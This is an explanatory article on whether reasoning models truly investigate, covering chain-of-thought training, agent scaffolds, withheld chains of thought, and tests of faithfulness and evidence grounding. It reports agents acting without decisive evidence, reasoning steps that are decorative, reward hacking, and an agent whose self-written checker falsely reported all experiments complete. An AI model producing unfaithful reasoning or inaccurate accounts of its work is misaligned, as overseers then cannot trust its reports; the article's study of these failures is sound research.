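# Whether reasoning models investigate or only appear to

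## What is a reasoning model, and what happens in one session?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out its working before it answers. The working can run to many pages and may include a plan, a calculation, the word "wait", and a return to an earlier step for a fresh attempt. Many current systems also search the web or run code along the way. To a reader, this looks like someone investigating a question. Researchers disagree about whether the model really finds and tests answers this way or only appears to, and their evidence varies with the model and the task. Most of their tests rely on some detail of how these models produce text, how companies train them, or how much of the working an outsider can see.

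### Text, one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text (a word or part of a word), each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. From a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software uses those probabilities to pick one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A paragraph of output takes a hundred or more of these runs. Engineers call the sequence the context. Only the context and the model's weights, which are fixed by training, can influence the next token. The context has a maximum length, called the context window, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that this limit covers both input and output.

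A reasoning model's own words become part of its input. A researcher can stop the model, change a line of its working and restart it from there. The restarted model has no way to tell the altered text from its own, as Alona Fyshe explains in *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian research institute Amii. Several of the experiments on written reasoning depend on this.

Writing things down can also help because of how the models are built. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. In a single run, information passes up through the stack once. A longer input adds computation within each layer but doesn't add layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only as text, when the model writes a token and reads it on the next run. For this reason, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*,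 describe the written text as a form of working memory.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) states the argument mathematically. It treats one run, or any fixed number of runs, as a circuit of constant depth, and shows that on some problems such a circuit can do no better than guess once the input is long enough. One of the test problems amounts to tracking a series of shuffles of five objects and naming the final arrangement. Small transformers that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle solved the problem at every length tested, up to 128 shuffles. Transformers trained to answer directly could handle short series, but did no better than guessing as the series became too long for their number of layers.

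This argument covers only problems that need many steps in sequence. A model may answer an easy question without relying on the text it writes first. The proof also doesn't require the text to be readable, or faithful in the sense of reporting what actually produced the answer, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Korbak and colleagues think, though no theorem proves it, that people can by default understand the reasoning current models write, because these models learned from human writing and tend to use words in their ordinary meanings.

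### From prompting to training

The working that a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) obtained it without any training by putting a few worked examples (eight for most of the arithmetic tests) before the question. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The method more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. Models well below about 100 billion parameters gained nothing and wrote fluent but illogical chains.

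The same team ran two controls that bear on the working-memory idea. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the working, and in the other it wrote the working after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than ordinary prompting, so the benefit, at least in those models, seemed to come from the content of the steps and their position before the answer.

In May 2022 another paper, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, introduced the instruction to "think step by step". Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024, as a specialised extension of that trick. The original trick was an instruction in the prompt, whereas OpenAI trained o1 to produce a chain of thought and use it well. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition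 for strong American high-school students, with one attempt at each. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning.

OpenAI's announcement left out most of the training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in January 2025.

### What the training rewards

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, begins with an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to copy. For each question the model produced 16 outputs, each with working and a final answer. A simple program then scored them. It gave one reward for a correct answer, which it established by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. It gave a second reward, with the same weight, for placing the working between the right markers.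 The training procedure compared each output with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Here rᵢ is the reward of output i. Training makes that output more probable if Aᵢ is positive and less probable if Aᵢ is negative, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. If 4 of the 16 outputs are correct and all 16 have the right format, Aᵢ is about +1.73 for each correct output and about −0.58 for each wrong one. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs grew longer and contained more checking and backtracking, including a much-quoted "aha moment".

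The formula does not take the content of the working into account. If two mistakes in a chain cancel out and the answer is right, the chain gets the same +1.73 as a sound one. A chain that had no influence on the answer also gets this reward if the answer is right. DeepSeek chose this design because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model could discover, and because they had seen that scoring by neural networks is open to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task well.

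The alternative is to score the intermediate steps as well. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off. Outcome rewards are hard to cheat if the checker is sound, but they don't show which steps were useful. Step rewards do, but they usually have to come from a learned model, which can be biased or gamed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that outcome checks can also reject correct solutions because the model formatted the answer differently. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), recent studies of training on checkable answers have still rewarded the final answer almost exclusively, although a 2022 comparison had found that this often produced "flaky" reasoning.

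In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 types of task and measured how much its answers depended on its reasoning before and after training. Accuracy generally improved, but this dependence fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. It increased reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, which fits the idea that reasoning matters when a task is hard to do without it. A model this small is a poor guide to how common such falls are in large commercial systems, but the result shows that they can happen under outcome rewards.

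Rewarding only the answer also has an advantage. Korbak and colleagues point out that training then puts no direct pressure on the chain to look careful or well behaved. But Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that the chances of such training pushing the chain to be faithful "are not very high".

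DeepSeek-R1, the model DeepSeek released for general use, had more complicated training than R1-Zero, whose chain of thought was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore started R1 on thousands of examples written in a conversational, human-like style and added a reward for keeping to one language. A later stage used trained models to score helpfulness and harmlessness, and the harmlessness score covered the chain of thought as well as the final answer. So if R1's chain of thought sounds like a person thinking aloud, that is partly because DeepSeek trained it on text written that way.

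### Tools, agents and scaffolds

R1-Zero worked from the question and its own text. An agent is a model that also uses tools, running in a loop in which it reads the results and produces its next action. The model still only writes text, so to search the web it writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model (Bolin calls it the "harness"), recognises the request, carries it out, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that a single run of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can include hundreds of calls. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and the model continues from this condensed record of what it has done.

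These systems alternate between chain of thought and tool calls. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, describes reasoning between tool calls and gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Anthropic's equivalent guide, *Thinking*, says that several recent Claude models can also write short progress notes between tool calls, telling the person watching what they have just found and what they will do next. These notes are separate from the reasoning.

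### An invented session

A session is one continuous run on a task, from the request to the final answer, and its transcript records everything in it. The session below and the lighthouse in it are invented.

| Move | What enters the context | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How old was the Marrow Point lighthouse when it became automatic? | The user |
| Plan | Find the year of construction and the year of automation, then subtract | The model |
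| First search | A request to search for the lighthouse's history | The model writes it and the scaffold runs it |
| Surprising result | A tourist page with a construction date of 1912, an automation date of 1986 and a mention of a keeper's diary from 1887 | Outside |
| "Wait" | A remark that a keeper in 1887 makes no sense if the tower dates from 1912, so there may have been an earlier one | The model |
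| Second search | A request to search for an older lighthouse on the site | The model writes it and the scaffold runs it |
| Second result | An archive page on a wooden tower, first lit in 1871 and destroyed by fire in 1910 | Outside |
| Answer | The present tower was 74 years old; the first lighthouse there had gone into service 115 years earlier | The model |

Only the question and the two search results came from outside the model. The searches certainly took place, because the scaffold ran them and stored the results. No similar record confirms the model's remarks about them. The sentence beginning with "wait" may have led to the second search, or the model might have run that search anyway. The first page already gave the figure of 74 years, so the second search could only confirm it or add to it. Reading the transcript more closely cannot settle such points, and researchers have devised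 separate tests for the written steps, the corrections, the searches and the use of the evidence.

### What outsiders can read

Outsiders see only an incomplete transcript from the best-known commercial models. Since o1, OpenAI has withheld raw chains of thought and shown a summary instead. In 2024, it said it wanted to be able to monitor the chain for signs such as manipulation of the user. It believed this required not training the chain to follow company policy or user preferences, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. It also cited competitive advantage. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which developers can request summaries of the model's raw thoughts.

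Anthropic currently offers no setting that returns a model's raw chain of thought. Recent Claude models return no reasoning text by default. When summaries are turned on, a different model writes them, and a progress note for the user looks the same as a summary of the reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries.

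Open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, can be downloaded and run by anyone, and their raw reasoning is visible. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass on this text, which the company's hosted models don't provide. The software developer Armin Ronacher uses gpt-oss to explain that a reasoning trace is ordinary text, separated from the answer by special markers.

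Many studies use open-weight models for this reason. Researchers can read the whole chain, delete or alter a step, restart the model and examine its internal activity. With a closed model, they can change the question, compare the answers, and look at the tool calls and any summary the company provides. A summary is weak evidence of what the full chain contained because it may omit steps. The open models are often smaller and older than the best commercial ones, and all the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings about reasoning models may not always apply to the newest products.

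## What would distinguish an investigation from the appearance of one?

Most of the vocabulary for reasoning models comes from descriptions of people, such as saying that a model thinks, checks its work or has an "aha moment". In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised programmers for using "wishful mnemonics", which name parts of a program after the abilities the programmers hope to build. A researcher who labels the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what still needs to be shown, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

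In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) extended the warning to the names of tests. When programs beat people on "reading comprehension" datasets, the press ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading, although programs could score well on many such datasets by exploiting statistical shortcuts. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about "thinking traces" and prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens". In the lighthouse session, following McDermott's advice would mean renaming the remark that begins with "wait" as step G0034, and then asking what would show that the step checked anything.

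### Four questions that researchers can test

The question of whether a model investigates is too broad for one experiment, but researchers can test four narrower questions. The lighthouse session, in which the model subtracted 1912 from 1986, gives an example of each.

1. Does the answer depend on the written steps? If a researcher changes 1912 to 1902 in the working and restarts the model from there, a model that relies on its working should give a different age.
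2. Do revisions repair errors? After a "wait", wrong answers should become right more often than right answers become wrong.
3. Does the model seek what it lacks? If the decisive date is on a page it hasn't opened, it should look for that page before answering.
4. Does the evidence move the conclusion? If the tourist page gave 1990 as the year of automation, the answer should be 78 years instead of 74.

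A good human investigator would usually do well on all four. For a model, success on one is weak evidence of success on another.

### Passing one test and failing another

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) separated judging evidence from gathering it. It tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. In one version the model only had to allow, block or defer a proposed action, while in the other it had to collect the facts through tool calls and then act. Three of the agents faced the same cases in both versions, and they were right at least 95% of the time when they only had to judge but at most 52% of the time when they had to gather the facts and act. Acting was rarely the difficulty, since in nine of the ten combinations of model and scaffold, agents that acted after establishing all the required facts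 succeeded at least 93% of the time.

An agent can also look for evidence and then act without it. In 43 cases, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable and ran agents built on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models. The agents still acted in 66 of 129 sessions, and in 65 of those 66 they called the tool that should have returned the record. These counts don't show whether the agents noticed the record was missing before they acted.

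*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that planned its own research and spent 83% of its steps on tests but none on explicitly updating its beliefs. The agent may have changed its view without recording it.

Correct decisions can also come with poor reasons. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, gave eight models tasks in which the first page often pointed to the wrong decision. The decisive evidence lay elsewhere, such as in a customer's order history. Another model graded the agents' stated reasoning against the facts of each case. Decision scores exceeded reasoning scores in 22 of 24 combinations of model and type of task. On tasks about moderating Reddit posts, Qwen-3 235B scored 76.7% for its decisions and 30.3% for its reasoning. The consistency of the gap is more informative than its size because the two scales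 aren't equivalent. An agent can guess the right action, and some near-equivalent actions earned 80% of the credit.

### Two agents, one transcript

Zhang and Li (2026) argue in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that nobody can answer the fourth question, about evidence and conclusions, from a single session. They consider an agent that receives a task and some data, runs code or other tools on the data, and gives an answer. A grader sees the transcript, the answer and the official solution.

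An evidence-grounded answer stays the same when irrelevant data change, but changes when the decisive evidence disappears or points the other way. Their proposition is that, for any transcript and answer an agent might produce from a given set of data, there are two possible agents that would both produce exactly that transcript and answer from those data but would respond differently to some change in the data. The grader therefore can't tell whether the answer is evidence-grounded.

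The proof constructs the two agents so that every tool call, result, sentence and final answer matches on the original data. They differ only on an edited version of the data that supports a different answer, where one agent switches to the new answer and the other keeps the old one. A grader who sees only the original session must therefore give both agents the same score.

The transcript of a single session can't prove that an agent relied on a file it read, though a careful transcript may make it more likely that the evidence mattered. This limit doesn't imply that stubborn agents are common. A transcript can rule out reliance on the data if it shows that the agent never looked at them, directly or through a tool.

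To address this, Zhang and Li edit the data and run the same agent again. For each question, they choose a calculation in advance to determine which answer the data support. They then prepare three more versions of the data. A null version changes only irrelevant details, such as row order. A withdrawn version removes the evidence needed to decide, and a reversed version makes the data support a different answer. They repeat the calculation on every edited file to confirm that the edit had the intended effect.

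The agent's answers to these versions define two properties, invariance and responsiveness. Responsiveness has one measure for reversed evidence and another for withdrawn evidence. Pr stands for the proportion of paired runs in which the condition holds:

Invariance = Pr[answer on the null version = answer on the original]

Responsiveness to reversal = Pr[answer on the reversed version = the answer those data support]

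Responsiveness to withdrawal = Pr[answer on the withdrawn version ≠ answer on the original, or the agent reports that the data don't support an answer]

Both invariance and responsiveness are necessary. An agent that ignores the data can have perfect invariance, and an agent that changes its answer after every edit will sometimes reach the right one. Because models vary from run to run, Zhang and Li compare invariance with how often two runs on the unedited data agree. On biology questions, they found agents that were highly accurate but much less responsive.

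### A refund dispute in four versions

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund a coffee grinder that never arrived. The shop refunds undelivered goods. The customer's account shows three earlier refund claims, which looks suspicious, but the order log shows that the courier couldn't find the address and returned the parcel to the warehouse, so the shop should refund the customer.

Agent A bases its decisions on the log, while Agent B approves every claim under £100. Both open the account page, notice the earlier claims, open the log, write that the courier returned the parcel, and approve the refund. Their transcripts are identical. A tester then runs each agent on edited versions of the log.

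| Version of the order log | Decision the log supports | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: the courier returned the parcel | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| Null: the same events under a new order number | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| Withdrawn: no entries after dispatch | None | Reports that the log doesn't settle the claim | Refund |
| Reversed: the customer signed for the parcel | Refuse | Refuse | Refund |

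Both agents are perfectly invariant here, but agent A responds correctly to the withdrawal and the reversal, while agent B responds to neither. A tester who forgot to update the official solution for the reversed log would mark agent B right and agent A wrong.

A tester needs many disputes and repeated runs, because an agent that decided by tossing a coin would get both the original and the reversed version of a dispute right a quarter of the time. It would also change its decision after half of the withdrawals. The formula counts these changes as responses, even though a random refusal is no better than a random refund. Zhang and Li therefore also report a stricter measure, which counts only an explicit statement that the data don't support an answer.

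Testers also need to make the edits carefully. If the account page still showed "returned to sender" after the tester had reversed the log, the agent would have two conflicting records and the correct response would be unclear. Hidden traces can also reveal an edit. While developing their tests, Zhang and Li found that one agent had detected a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file.

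A refund dispute avoids one difficulty of scientific questions, because no model could have learned during training whether a particular parcel arrived. A model may well have learned which gene marks a certain type of cell, and if a dataset shows the opposite, a biologist might reasonably suspect the dataset. A model that keeps its old answer after the data are reversed is therefore not always making a mistake, although Zhang and Li report that most of the runs that did so never mentioned a conflict.

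### What the criterion leaves open

Evidence grounding concerns how the answer relates to the evidence, and Zhang and Li state that it doesn't constrain the analysis in between. A hypothetical agent C looks only at the last line of the log. It refunds if the line contains "returned", refuses if it contains "signed", and otherwise reports that the log is insufficient. Agent C passes all four versions. It might also write two pages about the shop's policy and the customer's history that have no effect on its decision. Its answer would be evidence-grounded even though its working was mostly decorative, meaning that a researcher could remove it and barely change the answer.

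If the case were edited again so that a neighbour had signed for the parcel and kept it, agent C would wrongly refuse the refund. Testers can establish responsiveness only for the kinds of change they have tried. Zhang and Li describe responsiveness as necessary for data-driven reasoning but not sufficient for scientific quality.

### What each kind of test can show

Changing the evidence is one of several approaches, and each can miss something. The most direct is to read transcripts. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label the hypotheses, tests, evidence and changes of belief in transcripts from scientific agents. In 68% of the transcripts, an agent obtained a result and went on without incorporating it. The labels agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 25 transcripts, but they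 describe only the text, so they would miss any result that an agent used without mentioning it again.

Another approach is to delete or alter a written step and see whether the answer changes. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores steps this way, and acknowledges that its method may miss some of the ways a step influences the answer. For example, two steps may carry the same information, so that removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects deletion because a transcript with a missing step is unlike anything the agent would normally produce, so the agent's response may be an artefact of the gap. The paper prefers resampling, which means having the agent take the step again and comparing the outcomes. In a session with tools, an agent that loses one search result may also search again, and the answer then stays the same even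 though the original search had produced it.

With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect information in the activations, such as the answer the model is about to give. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but to learn whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and check whether the output changes.

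Tests that change the evidence face a similar problem, because the same information may appear in more than one place. In *DataTrace* (2026), agents had to trace faults in data systems. Whenever an agent first reached a record on the reference path to the cause, the testers replaced the record with an "access restricted" notice. The agents changed their diagnoses in only a modest share of cases. They may have ignored the records or found the same information elsewhere, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between the two. *DataTrace* concludes that its score for visiting the right records measures how much of the path an agent covered, not whether the diagnosis needed each record.

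Finally, researchers can set problems that nobody has solved, so that the model has no published solution to recall. They then need their own way of checking the result, because an agent's report may be wrong. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), an agent running Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check whether it had completed its experiments. The program reported 41 out of 41, but the agent had built the checklist from an incomplete schedule, and four planned experiments were missing.

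| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | What the agent opened, ran and wrote, and which files it never read | Whether the text or the files determined the answer |
| Cutting or altering steps | Whether the answer changes when a particular step changes | That a step was useless, if other steps could replace it |
| Probing activations | Whether information, such as the coming answer, is present inside the model | Whether the model uses that information, unless researchers also alter it; anything about models whose weights are closed |
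| Changing evidence | Whether the answer follows the data across the versions tested | How the agent got from the data to the answer, or how it would respond to other changes |
| Setting unsolved problems | Whether a system can produce a result that nobody had published | Which part of the work produced the result, or whether the same approach would succeed again |

### Does the process matter?

Some researchers doubt that these distinctions deserve so much attention, a disagreement that predates language models. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in a written conversation. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block responded by imagining a machine that looks up each reply in an astronomically large table. He argued that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour. Such a table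 could also pass every test that changes the evidence if it were large enough to hold a suitable entry for every version of the data.

Melanie Mitchell and OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck discussed the modern form of the dispute in interviews with Quanta Magazine. Mitchell accepts that how much the process matters depends on the use. AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, relies on statistical associations that nobody has spelled out, and it seems to work. But Mitchell also said that "you want the right answer for the right reason", because that lets people trust a system, including in fields where they can't easily verify its results. Bubeck said that OpenAI is trying to build models that solve problems that matter, and that it is "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do". But he also told the magazine that the model reasons as a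 human would.

Ríos-García and colleagues go further than Mitchell, arguing that the process behind a scientific result determines whether anyone is justified in believing it. They say that if an agent reaches a correct answer while ignoring contrary evidence, its reliability on new problems is unknown, and scoring only its answers can't reveal the fault. They contrast current agents with DENDRAL, a 1965 program whose steps anyone could inspect. It identified molecules by listing candidate structures and eliminating those that didn't fit the measurements.

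Kambhampati and colleagues are among the sharpest critics of claims that models reason, but they largely agree with Bubeck on one practical point. They think people should decide whether to trust a solution by checking it, not by how convincing the working looks. But Kambhampati also wants an explanation of why the models succeed, and suspects that they mostly retrieve patterns from their training data.

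Much of the dispute depends on whether someone can check the result independently. A valid mathematical proof is valid however the model found it, and a proof checker can confirm it without reading the chain of thought. Bubeck's attitude carries little risk for such results. Checking a refund decision properly means opening the order log and repeating the investigation, which is the work a shop uses an agent to avoid. The shop therefore has to rely on the agent's past record, which may depend on circumstances that change. Agent B, which approves every small claim, is right 95% of the time in a month when 95% of small claims are genuine. If people find out and the genuine share falls to 60%, its accuracy falls to 60% too.

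Tests of responsiveness can reveal this weakness before the claims change. They also test what a system can do, which is what Bubeck wants to discuss. The tester observes only the agent's decisions, but on several versions of the same case.

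## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

To test whether an answer depends on a written step, such as the subtraction in the lighthouse session, researchers alter the step and see whether the answer changes. They may delete it, put a small error in it, or have the model write a new one. Some then make the model answer immediately, while others let it keep writing, which gives it a chance to make up for the change. Both the type of change and the timing of the answer affect the result a good deal.

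### A score for each step

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, released in October 2025 and since extended to newer models, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues score each sentence of a model's reasoning by changing its numbers by up to 3, or deleting the sentence if it has none. They then append "The final result is" and record the probability the model gives to the answer it reached after its full reasoning. They do this both with the earlier steps intact and with errors in those steps.

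If y* is the original answer and P is the probability the model gives it, the score comes from two differences:

Necessity effect = P(y* | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps intact, step altered)

Sufficiency effect = P(y* | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps altered, step altered)

True Thinking Score = ½ (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

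The necessity effect is how much altering a step damages the answer when the earlier steps are sound. The sufficiency effect is how far the original step can restore the answer when the earlier steps are wrong. Because the formula takes absolute values, a step that pushes the model away from its final answer also counts as influential.

Suppose a school buys 15 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 30 pens. A model asked how many are left writes that 15 × 12 = 180, that 180 − 30 = 150, and then, as a check, that 150 + 30 = 180. The probabilities below for the answer 150 are invented.

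| Step tested | Earlier steps | P with original step | P with altered step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 − 30 = 150 | Intact | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 180 − 30 = 150 | Altered | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Check: 150 + 30 = 180 | Intact | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.002 |
| Check: 150 + 30 = 180 | Altered | 0.420 | 0.416 | 0.004 |

The subtraction scores ½ (0.28 + 0.50) = 0.39 and the check scores ½ (0.002 + 0.004) = 0.003. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. The check in this example is correct, but when the earlier lines contain errors, the model follows those lines and ignores the check. The team found real checks like this, including one in which Nvidia's Nemotron3-Nano verified a trigonometric simplification. Altering the numbers changed the probability of its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion.

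On MATH, a collection of competition problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps were decorative by this measure, as were nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. All three are open-weight models. Kimi-K2.6 has about a trillion parameters, so the problem isn't confined to small models, although larger ones generally had fewer decorative steps. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations. A few steps had most of the influence. For example, in a 7-billion-parameter model working on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

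The team also removed steps in bulk. When they cut the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps and prompted it with what remained, it kept most of its accuracy on MATH. When they cut the highest-scoring steps instead, accuracy fell quickly. They then trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano on 300 chains with the lowest-scoring half removed. Its working on MATH shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. (This is a cut of one third. The 66% reduction in the paper's abstract appears to be the share that remained.)

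A further experiment suggests that the score reflects a real difference inside the model. The team took the average activations of high-scoring steps, subtracted those of steps that scored zero, and added the difference to a step the model had been ignoring. This made one 7-billion-parameter model follow an altered step to a wrong answer in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. The technique could also make models use correct checks they had ignored, which fixed at best about half of the wrong answers that came from ignoring them. The models were evidently able to use sentences that they ordinarily ignored.

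Even so, a low score has more than one possible cause. The model may have read the step, identified the altered number as a mistake and ignored it. A sentence such as "let me convert this to decimal first" may also score low because the model must answer immediately, before it can write out the conversion.

### Deleting sentences from commercial models

Zhao's method needs the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, which companies often don't provide. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a simpler test that works on any model with a public interface. They asked 16 models to reason step by step on up to six kinds of task, including classifying film reviews as positive or negative and solving the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They then gave each model the question again, along with its reasoning minus one sentence, and asked for an answer.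 They define necessity as the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency as the share that lead to the same answer when the model receives only the question and that sentence.

They also measured how much accuracy each model gained from reasoning, compared with answering directly, and used the two results to define three modes:

- Genuine reasoning: accuracy rises by more than 20 points, and more than 20% of sentences are necessary.
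- Scaffolding: accuracy rises by more than 20 points, but few individual sentences are necessary.
- Decoration: reasoning adds little accuracy and few sentences are necessary.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
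| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |

Basu and Chakraborty cite o4-mini and, on mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 as examples of genuine reasoning. Their example of scaffolding is Kimi-K2.5 on mathematics, because reasoning raised its accuracy by 94 points even though almost no single sentence was necessary. Their example of decoration is GPT-5.4 on film reviews. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the steps matter.

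The figures for o4-mini are doubtful. Every request still contained the film review, and there were only two possible answers, so random guessing would have matched the model's earlier answer about half the time. o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time. The most likely explanation is that most of its replies contained no answer the scoring program could read, and the program counted these as changed answers. If so, the same fault would have inflated the necessity figure. Kimi-K2.5's scaffolding result is doubtful for a similar reason. The model scored 0% on film reviews in three formats that asked for a direct answer. Basu and Chakraborty take this to mean that it can't classify reviews without reasoning, but random guessing would have been right about half the time.

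The results can depend heavily on whether the scoring program reads the answers correctly. An early version of the program looked for topic names in the wrong order when it scored the news article task. After the researchers fixed this, Claude Opus's necessity score on that task fell from 73% to 3.5%, and its accuracy rose from 27% to 86%.

The conclusion about reinforcement learning is also uncertain, because the two DeepSeek-R1 models in the test were distilled versions, meaning existing models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on text written by R1. If their answers depend more on the written steps, the reason may be imitation of R1's text rather than reinforcement learning. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, reinforcement learning made answers less dependent on reasoning in nearly half the tasks, so it does not consistently increase that dependence.

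The low figures are more trustworthy because a sufficiency of 98% means that GPT-5.4's answers were readable. But the deleted sentences came from GPT-5.4's visible explanation, because OpenAI withholds the raw chain of thought. A model with a hidden chain could also solve the whole problem again before answering the shortened prompt. For closed models, the test can therefore show whether the model needs its visible explanation to reach the answer, but not whether it needed its hidden reasoning.

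One example review read "very, very slow", and GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences explaining why this was negative. Unsurprisingly, removing any one of them didn't change the answer. Basu and Chakraborty therefore wrote artificial reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. For three models whose steps had been mostly decorative, 28% to 35% of sentences were necessary in these reviews, compared with 3% to 18% when a single word decided the answer. The same model can evidently depend more on its written steps when it has to weigh conflicting cues.

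### When a removable step is still needed

Suppose the model in the pen problem writes "15 × 12 = 180" and, two lines later, "so there are 180 pens in total". If a tester deletes either line but keeps the other, the model still answers 150. If the tester deletes both, the model may well get the answer wrong. The answer depends on the figure of 180, but deleting one line at a time doesn't show this because the figure appears twice.

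This is the main objection to reading "removable" as "unused". Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model had k independent routes to the answer, deleting one step could break at most one route, so necessity could be no higher than 1/k. They then argue that GPT-5.4, with a necessity of 0.1% on film reviews, would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd.

The argument gets the inequality backwards. If necessity is at most 1/k, where k is the number of routes, then a necessity of 0.1% means there are at most 1,000 routes. Two separate routes would be enough to make necessity that low, because if each is sufficient by itself, no single deletion changes the answer and necessity is zero. In the film test, one route is always available because the review is in the prompt.

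Tests on open models, where researchers can see the full chain, suggest that many reasoning steps are redundant. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) removed steps one at a time from the reasoning of four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, on GSM8K and a set of 500 MATH problems. In every combination of model and dataset, at most 8.9% of the steps were individually critical. For three of the four models, the share was lower on MATH, although its problems are harder. The paper attributes this to harder problems producing longer chains, in which any one step contributes less. If so, the critical share is a poor measure of how much reasoning a problem takes.

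In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), changing or deleting one step also had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model could recover the answer from the other steps even after losing an important one. Its main experiments therefore remove all but a chosen group of steps to test whether those are enough.

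*Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) takes a similar approach, looking for a minimal core, a reduced set of steps that still supports the answer. The steps outside the core made up 58% of the total on easy problems, 46% on medium ones and 34% on hard ones. So on hard problems about two thirds of the steps had to stay, far more than the few per cent that single deletions would suggest, though the two studies used different set-ups. Redundancy also depended on how the researchers divided the text. It was 51% when they treated each sentence as a step and 33% when they treated each paragraph as one.

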